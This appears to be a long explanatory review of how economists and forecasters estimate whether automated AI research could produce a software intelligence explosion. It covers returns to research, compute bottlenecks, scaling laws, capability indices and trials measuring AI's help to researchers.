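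Another limit is how much research can be done in parallel. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's present computing power could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed as much computing power to run as today's systems. In the standard model, each doubling of that workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, no matter how large the workforce gets. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, often in that order.

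Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise the limit. If they raise it as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only as fast as the technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

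Trammell's result means that an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion with fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find out when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. He says the relevant quantity has barely been studied.

Software efficiency must also have a ceiling. Chan and colleagues accept that r will eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but say that nobody knows how far away these limits are. Some parts of the software are probably close to their limits already. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, and so can at most become twice as efficient. Parts that AI cannot improve also limit the overall gain. If two steps of training each use half the computation,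 eliminating the computation in one step only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding, and then progress slows until it gets better at finding others.

### Where the likeness to the climate breaks down

The gain formula holds for AI only while AI does part of the research and v stays roughly constant. Under those conditions, better measurements of f would narrow the range of growth rates, just as they narrow the range of warming. Three differences make the range harder to narrow for AI.

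The climate's f is a sum of separate feedbacks, so one badly known feedback can supply nearly all the uncertainty, as clouds did. In Cunningham and colleagues' main loop, f is a product. It multiplies the returns to research by the response of research to capability and by the response of capability to efficiency. In a product, proportional errors combine. If each of the three has an independent error of 20% and f is 0.6, the gain runs from about 1.6 to 5.2. Learning one of them perfectly would narrow this only to about 1.8 to 4.3. The narrowing would be much greater if one link had a far larger error than the others. (AI also has feedbacks that add. Revenue from better AI pays for more chips, for example, though this takes longer because somebody has to build them.)

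AI companies are also trying to increase v, so f may change before researchers have measured it well. A gain of 10 takes six years to build up, and it would never arrive if f passed 1 during that time.

The largest difference is in the equations. The equation for the climate's heat budget follows from the conservation of energy, and scientists argue mainly about the numbers to put into it. The takeoff formula, R^a · A^(−b), is a convenient curve that fits past data. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth would be in an intelligence explosion. They also find it unclear what A should measure, since existing estimates of r use the efficiency of training, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the efficiency of running trained models.

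Several equations can fit the same past data but predict different futures. With an r of 1.2, the standard model leads to an explosion, while Trammell's version may lead to steady growth and Ord's to a fast but finite climb. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless researchers make strong assumptions about the form of the equation. This applies fully to growth without limit, but a takeoff needs only a finite stretch of progress. If r stayed above 1 for ten doublings, that would be enough for a thousandfold improvement, whatever happened afterward.

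## Estimates of research returns from past data

In the standard model, the returns to research, r, determine whether fully automated research speeds up or slows down. Researchers estimate r from how fast research effort and software efficiency grew over the same past period. If both grew steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

In a hypothetical field, research effort grows by 20% a year and software efficiency by 44%. After ten years, research effort is 6.2 times as large (2.6 doublings) and the software is 38 times as efficient (5.3 doublings). Efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of research effort, so r is 2. But if the 20% covered only universities, and total effort, including companies, had grown by 50% a year, the same software record would give an r of 0.9. Much of the trouble with real estimates comes from this kind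 of error in measuring research effort.

### Returns in six fields

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for the US economy and for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. The software includes SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a long logical formula true, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. It also includes reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error and is more efficient when it needs fewer trials.

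| Field | Period | Estimate of r | 90% interval | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1948–2014 | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 | 0.27 |
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |

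(The first two intervals follow from the published standard errors, assuming a bell curve. The one for the US economy also assumes that more research does not slow progress down.)

Chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much stronger each new version plays, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into savings in computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes that the developers completed each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives a research return of 2.4. A statistical model fitted to 255 measurements, which also accounts for the timing of the gains, gives 0.83. The division works only if growth has settled into a steady pace, and in chess it apparently hadn't. According to the fitted model, if testing had kept growing by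 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually have slowed to about 19% a year.

In the US economy, research and productivity rose together so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974. As a result, 66 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations for estimating the model's two exponents separately. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that the research they counted had no effect on productivity.

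For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of software progress over the whole period, and they measured research by counting the authors who published on the subject. They started with a very broad prior for r, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that single rate. The resulting intervals look narrow for so little data, and one observation is not enough to test whether the model fits. The estimates for these fields are also fairly close to what simple division gives, partly because the prior treats steady growth as the typical case. Chess is the only software field with enough data to check that assumption, and simple division gave an estimate for chess that was too high by a factor of three.

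Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives chess more weight than the other software fields because the chess data are better. It still considers returns above 1 very plausible for software, but warns that the threshold of 1 is not exact for every field, since the vision figures, for example, measure the efficiency of training AI and not of running it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's later simulation of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses 1.25 as the typical return for software, but allows for about a tenfold uncertainty in the related exponent.

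### From computer vision to automated AI research

None of these fields is AI research done by AI on a fixed stock of chips, so forecasters have to adjust the estimates by judgement. Eth and Davidson drew heavily on Epoch's estimates in 2025 and, according to Tadepalli, arrived at a range of 1 to 4. Later that year, Davidson and Houlden set out their adjustments step by step in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They started with data from computer vision, which they considered the best on the question.

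| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| The largest available hardware would stop growing | 1.7 |
| Gains get harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The fifth step adjusts for efficiency gains that came from growing hardware. Each new generation of chips let researchers try algorithms that work only at a larger scale, where the easiest improvements were still available. With a fixed stock of chips, these gains would run out. To estimate their size, Davidson and Houlden compared two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch had found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI had measured only the computation needed to reach one fixed level of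 performance, and found a doubling every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied r by 9/16.

The fourth step, which cuts r by a quarter because compute is held fixed, is more doubtful. Their model gives labour and experimental compute equal weight in research. If the two had grown equally fast in the past, half of the measured progress would be due to compute, and holding compute fixed should halve r. They chose the smaller cut because the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and companies could not run more of those even while their compute was growing. Halving r and leaving the other steps unchanged gives a final r of 0.8 instead of 1.2. Starting from Epoch's estimate for chess instead of vision would give about 0.7, although some of the steps make less sense for a chess program. Either choice is defensible, and either would change the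 central forecast from accelerating to slowing progress.

Davidson and Houlden allowed for this by using a range from one third of 1.2 to three times 1.2, or 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal proportional steps. They report a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after AI takes over the research. That figure follows from the range they chose, because 58% of it, measured in proportional steps, lies above 1.

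### From r to years of progress

Their simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips then stays fixed. Each run draws four inputs at random:

- the immediate speed-up of software progress, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8
- r, from 0.4 to 3.6
- the room left for improvement, from 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace
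- the extent to which more labour raises the pace of research, where the median is an exponent of 0.3, so that doubling the labour makes progress 23% faster

The outcome is how many years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, occur in a single year. It is at least three years in 57% of the runs and at least ten in 18%. Forethought rounds these shares to 60% and 20% and advises against trusting the exact numbers.

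If the speed-up is fixed at 8 and the exponent at 0.3, and the limits of software are ignored, the first year brings about 1 year's worth of progress when r is 0.4, about 2 when r is 0.7, and 4 when r is 1. When r is 3.6, the software reaches whatever limit exists in about three months. If r were 0.4, no values of the other parameters within the simulation's ranges would produce three years of progress in one year.

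The initial speed-up matters just as much. If r were exactly 1 and the limits were far away, software progress would continue at the speed it reached on the first day. With software supplying half of normal AI progress, fitting three years of AI progress into one would take a speed-up of at least 6, and fitting in ten years would take at least 20. Under the assumed range for the speed-up, the probabilities of reaching those levels are 60% and 17%, almost the same as the simulation's results. Even a perfect measurement of r as 1 would therefore leave this forecast roughly unchanged.

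The range for the speed-up is mostly based on judgement. When asked directly, five AI researchers gave answers that imply software progress would be about 10 times as fast. Other methods gave estimates of 15, 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

### Two answers on labour and compute

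The simulation also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute (σ) is exactly 1, so a fixed stock of chips never caps research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on the fact that compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix.

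They estimated σ in two ways. Measuring compute in the ordinary way, as a number of arithmetic operations, gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers replace each other easily. Measuring it as the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models gave −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

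The same records can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a quarter of its earlier level while wages stay the same, and a company responds by buying 32 times as much compute per researcher. The price has halved twice and the quantity has doubled five times, so σ is 2.5. Now suppose that the company's largest model has also become 32 times as big. A full-scale experiment needs 32 times as much compute at a quarter of the price, so it costs eight times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher, so σ is 0 when calculated from experiments instead of compute.

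The first calculation is right if small experiments stay informative as models grow, and the second is right if useful experiments have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu note one piece of evidence against the first. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely.

However, the second calculation has weaker data. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu found one press report, which put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of full-scale experiments stayed constant, so the second estimate depends almost entirely on changes in headcount. They say that it could be badly wrong. Epoch's Josh You, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, later estimated that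 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Definitions explain some of the gap, but training is the larger use in the first figure and experiments are the larger use in the second.

Forecasters who need a value for σ usually take one from other work. Several models of AI and economic growth use 0.5 to 0.67, and Tadepalli traces these values to estimates of how easily machines and workers replace each other across the whole economy. His own value of 0.61 comes from *GATE*. He says that no direct estimate exists for research tasks, so he lets σ vary from 0 to 0.83.

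The r needed for an explosion on fixed chips depends on σ. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an r above 1 is enough if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research has to exceed 1. Compute makes up roughly two thirds of research spending at AI companies, so labour's weight would be about one third and r would have to exceed 3. Among Epoch's fields, only SAT solvers reach that. Forethought's 1.2 already includes a discount for fixed compute, so it needs to exceed only 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require improvements to become easier to find as software gets better, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

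### What growth in step conceals

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, made a rough estimate of r for language models. Efficiency had tripled each year, as had the companies' staff and experimental compute, which gives an r of 1. Because staff and compute grew at the same rate, the estimate didn't depend on how much each had contributed.

A forecast of takeoff speed depends heavily on how much past progress came from researchers' ideas and how much from extra compute. Millions of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could keep progress going if ideas produced all of it, but would achieve very little if compute did. Past growth looks the same in both cases. Climate scientists had the same trouble separating the effects of greenhouse gases from those of aerosols in the thermometer record.

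Chan and colleagues raise the same objection to the existing estimates of r, which all come from a period of rapidly growing compute. Some of the measured software progress may have been possible only because of that growth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, brings much larger savings in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they knew that larger scale was coming. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find methods suited to the compute they had. Past data cannot show how much they would find, since nobody at the frontier has worked under those conditions.

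Measuring the research itself is no easier, because a count that is too narrow leaves out neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed, and one that is too broad includes people who contributed nothing. Tadepalli's values of r range from 0.8 to 4.4 depending on what counts as research. He estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two figures gives his central r of 1.07. If experimental compute is also counted, research input has grown 3.2-fold a year and r is 0.8. If the count is instead all research and engineering staff in the sector, whose number grows by only 23% a year, r is 4.4.

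The same is true of the efficiency estimates. Tadepalli combines four, the slowest of which counts only gains that do not depend on model size. Used alone, the slowest would give an r of 0.1 and the fastest would give 1.4. His 95% interval leaves out some of this structural uncertainty because he based its width mainly on the uncertainty reported in each source, not on the differences between sources.

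More years of data might help, since staff and compute may no longer grow at similar rates. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labour grows much faster than the stock of chips, their effects should become easier to tell apart. But public data has become scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running AI for research, and little on the compute used to train models since 2024. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate either of the growth rates needed to estimate r.

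### Whether the ranges have narrowed

Tadepalli lists the main published estimates, including two from 2025 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column below shows the top of each range divided by the bottom, so a smaller number means a narrower range.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 2.9 |
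| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | AI software | – | 1–4 | 4 |
| Forethought, 2025 | Automated AI research | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 9 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Efficiency of AI labour | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 5.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Language models | 1 | None | – |

The ranges have not shrunk since 2024. The closest comparison over time is in computer vision, where the range moved down slightly but stayed just as wide in proportion. The two estimates that aim most directly at automated AI research have the widest ranges, largely because they are meant to include uncertainties that a single field's growth rates leave out. This resembles Dessler's account of climate sensitivity, but two years is too short to tell whether estimates of r will follow the same course.

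The central estimates for AI since 2025 are closer together, between 1 and 1.9, but much of this agreement comes from reusing the same measurements. Forethought started with Epoch's figure for computer vision. Tadepalli's average includes the measurement of computer vision progress behind that figure and a 2024 Epoch study of language models. Cunningham and colleagues also took their tripling of efficiency from that 2024 study. An error in those few measurements would shift most of the estimates in the same direction, and even a modest shift could matter because the central values are so close to the threshold of 1.

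## Estimates of how capability rises with compute

Researchers don't observe the efficiency of AI software directly, so they usually estimate how much of a model's improvement came from extra training compute and credit the rest to better software. Estimates of r for language models therefore depend on how much extra compute improves a model. Researchers know this fairly well for prediction error but much less well for capability.

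### What ten times the compute buys

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its prediction error, called the loss, is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use more compute.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell as compute to the power −0.050, so ten times the compute cut it by 11%. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The best model size for a given amount of compute grew as compute to the power 0.73, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

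Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the second exponent was wrong. They trained over 400 models and found an exponent of about 0.5, which means that model size and training text should each grow 3.2-fold when compute grows tenfold. The earlier team had mostly trained very small models. It had also used the same training schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used the same compute, on a wide range of tasks.

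Their formula for the loss is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training data, because text is not perfectly predictable.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected this law too, refitting it to 240 of the original data points recovered from a published graph. The new fit raised β from 0.28 to 0.37 and E from 1.69 to 1.82. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which also explained the narrow interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

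The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | – |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | – |
| Loss that more training can remove | 0.157 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Loss that remains (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.817 |
| Typical probability given to the correct token | 13.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |

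Ten times the compute removes a third of the removable loss but only 2.7% of the total. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, a small difference in estimated loss means a large difference in estimated compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard method returns. When extended to 300 times the largest run, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set, in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But in an artificial data set, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

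### From prediction error to capability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens take no special skill to predict. A model could get much better at predicting the few tokens that decide whether a proof is correct while its average loss hardly changed.

Test scores change with compute in a different way from the loss. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations did little or no better than random guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports a rise of about 17 points on a set of hard mathematics problems, with much more noise. The loss formula does not include the threshold, the slopes, or what developers do after the main training, such as teaching a model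 to reason at length before it answers.

Task length is a more practical measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in compute but share a training method. The paper estimates an elasticity of 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. It infers many of the task lengths from other tests, and the trend flattens somewhat for the largest models.

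*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, rising toward 100% as capability exceeds difficulty and falling toward 0% as it drops below. Fitting such curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests puts all the models on one scale, even those that never took the same test. The scale has no natural unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the steepness of the curves fits the scores equally well. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the unit and the zero point by choosing one test as the reference.

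Here is what ten times the compute buys on each yardstick. The last two rows use the figures of Cunningham and colleagues.

| Yardstick | Effect of ten times the compute | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 2.7% lower | −0.012 |
| Removable loss | 34% lower | −0.18 |
| Task length at 50% success | 2.8 times as long | 0.45 |
| Epoch index, at a score of 150 | 15 points higher | 0.04 |
| Exponential of the Epoch index | 3 million times as high | 6.5 |

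A forecaster estimating how strongly AI feeds back into AI research can use any of these yardsticks, as long as the next step uses the same one. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, each index point makes research 9% more productive, so a 15-point gain makes it about 3.6 times as productive. Describing the same gain as tasks 2.8 times as long would give the same result, because the yardstick appears only in the middle of the calculation.

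The two steps are hard to combine when one study measures the first in index points and another measures the second in task length. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of task length well, with an R² of 0.85. But combining their conversion with their estimate of how much compute adds to capability implies that ten times the compute multiplies task length by 4.2, instead of 2.8. Using their lowest and highest estimates for individual model families gives a range of 2.8 to 5.5.

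### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues model capability as

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, b was rising by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

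This result is very sensitive to k. If k is low, less of the observed improvement comes from compute and more from algorithms, and each unit of algorithmic improvement is equivalent to a larger saving of compute. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it.

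The table sets their estimate beside one by Whitfill and colleagues, based on task length, and three others that Tadepalli collected.

| What stays fixed | Yearly gain in efficiency | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of language models | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 (95%) |
| Score in image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Score on science questions, from the price of running open models | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
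| Task length | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 (95%) |
| Combined capability score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across model families) |

The central estimates are fairly close, but the last interval runs from no progress at all to a fiftyfold gain every year.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates treat an algorithm's advantage as a single number, the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to individual innovations. They removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total, and published estimates for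 the rest contributed a further factor of less than 10, so at small scale they could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

Next they compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design that it replaced, at several sizes. To reach an easy target for the loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. They extended the trend to the compute that notable models used in 2023:

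| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352-fold |
| Balancing model size and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total when measured in doublings.

The 88% figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the total greatly. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930 from the same study, apparently from an earlier version, so the estimated total seems to have halved since. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may have improved a lot. The evidence that the gap between the two designs grows is stronger than the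 evidence for its size in 2023.

If it's right, some measured "algorithmic progress" involved no new algorithms. For example, if a company trained the same transformer design every year with more compute, its models would seem to gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. They would show no gain relative to the previous year's transformer.

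This supports Chan and colleagues' objection that past software progress, made while compute was growing, may overstate how much is possible with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms do nothing until there is enough training compute to exploit them. Better algorithms could also be harder to find, since Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design that outperforms others only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

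But the finding doesn't imply that progress would nearly stop if compute froze at today's level. That level is already enormous, and a new design found after the freeze would immediately have whatever advantage it has at that scale. The LSTM experiments don't show how many such designs remain to be found.

Whitfill and colleagues forecast slower progress because they assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length. Under OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the forecast is not evidence against one. Compute is also still growing, with capacity up 2.6-fold in a year according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

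### Testing for acceleration

If compute and algorithms both improve at steady rates, and the value of compute stays the same, the capability index should rise in a straight line. An upward bend would mean something had changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for such a bend in four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

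The researchers fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Because a flexible curve can always fit past data, they judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its forecasts against later models, then added one more data point and repeated. The main test was the average forecast error over the following six months.

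Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training.

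A change in training methods is enough to explain this bend, so it does not show that AI was speeding up its own development. What matters most for takeoff is whether the acceleration happened once or is continuing. Two straight lines would mean a single shift, but on each measure several continuously accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

Detecting an acceleration quickly means accepting more false alarms. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their own method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none.

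### Degrees and index points

Climate scientists argue about how cold the ice age was, but they all mean the same thing by a degree. Fossil shells and satellites can therefore provide evidence about one quantity. Capability has no such unit, and the tests that define it wear out, often within months, as models approach perfect scores. The index changes too. In November 2026 its makers moved it to a Bayesian model, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. (METR also used a capability index when it assessed Anthropic.)

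AI researchers can measure the effect of compute through repeated experiments, a large advantage over climate scientists, who have only one planet to study. Hoffmann and colleagues could train several hundred models, which is why the model-size exponent settled so quickly. Their three methods gave 0.46 to 0.50, and the later re-estimate gave 0.51, all far below the 2020 estimate of 0.73. Uncertainty about this exponent has therefore narrowed within the range of compute that researchers have tested.

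Uncertainty about how capability responds to compute has not narrowed. The best direct estimates come from a few open model families released in 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models changed the trend. Estimates of algorithmic progress have become less certain as researchers moved from prediction error to the capabilities people care about. The top of the interval is 3.5 times the bottom for prediction error, 19 times for task length, and 50 times for the combined score. A leading company could probably reduce this uncertainty within months by using its current recipe to train models of several sizes and testing each one, though outsiders would benefit only if it published the results.

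## Experiments and observations of AI speeding up AI research

Past data can't separate the effect of researchers' ideas from that of extra compute, because AI companies increased both together. An experiment can vary one while holding the other constant. Another approach is to observe how AI contributes to research inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

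Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in established open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Allowing AI made the tasks take 19% longer.

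The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate than the developers'. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

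The slowdown occurred with the tools of early 2025, among people who knew their code unusually well, and it has little bearing on the tools of late 2026. Their misjudgement of their own speed matters more now, because much of the newer evidence is people's own reports of how fast they work.

METR ran another trial with newer tools, and its *February 2026 progress report* presents the new data as part of its work on AI research acceleration. The trial had become hard to run because many developers did not want to risk being randomly assigned to work without AI, a problem that grows as the tools become more useful. The tasks they held back were probably the ones on which AI helped most. METR thought developers had probably become faster with AI since the first trial, but the missing tasks made any exact figure unreliable.

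### How well models choose experiments

Faster coding helps AI research only if the experiments are worth running. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can tell which ones are. They gave each model eight research problems that don't appear online. In an example they published but did not use in the test, the task is to select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A small language model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts clean text.

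The model under test describes an experiment in words but writes no code. A second AI agent carries out the experiment on a single chip, and the model reads the results and proposes the next one. This continues until the chip has run for 40 hours or 120 hours have passed since the start. The second agent is the same in every run, so differences in the score come from which experiments the model chooses and what it concludes from them.

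Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best attempt at each problem was the baseline. If the best human needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for human runs. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

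The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' best scores, has doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Both trends can be right because once a researcher has found the easy gains, further experiments raise the score only slowly, so a slightly better model can match the expert's final score in far less time. The fast trend matters more to a company short of chips, while the slow trend is a better guide to whether AI will find things that people would have missed.

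Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions to look for new ideas, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% altered a known method. Forty hours on one chip may leave anyone little room to invent. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

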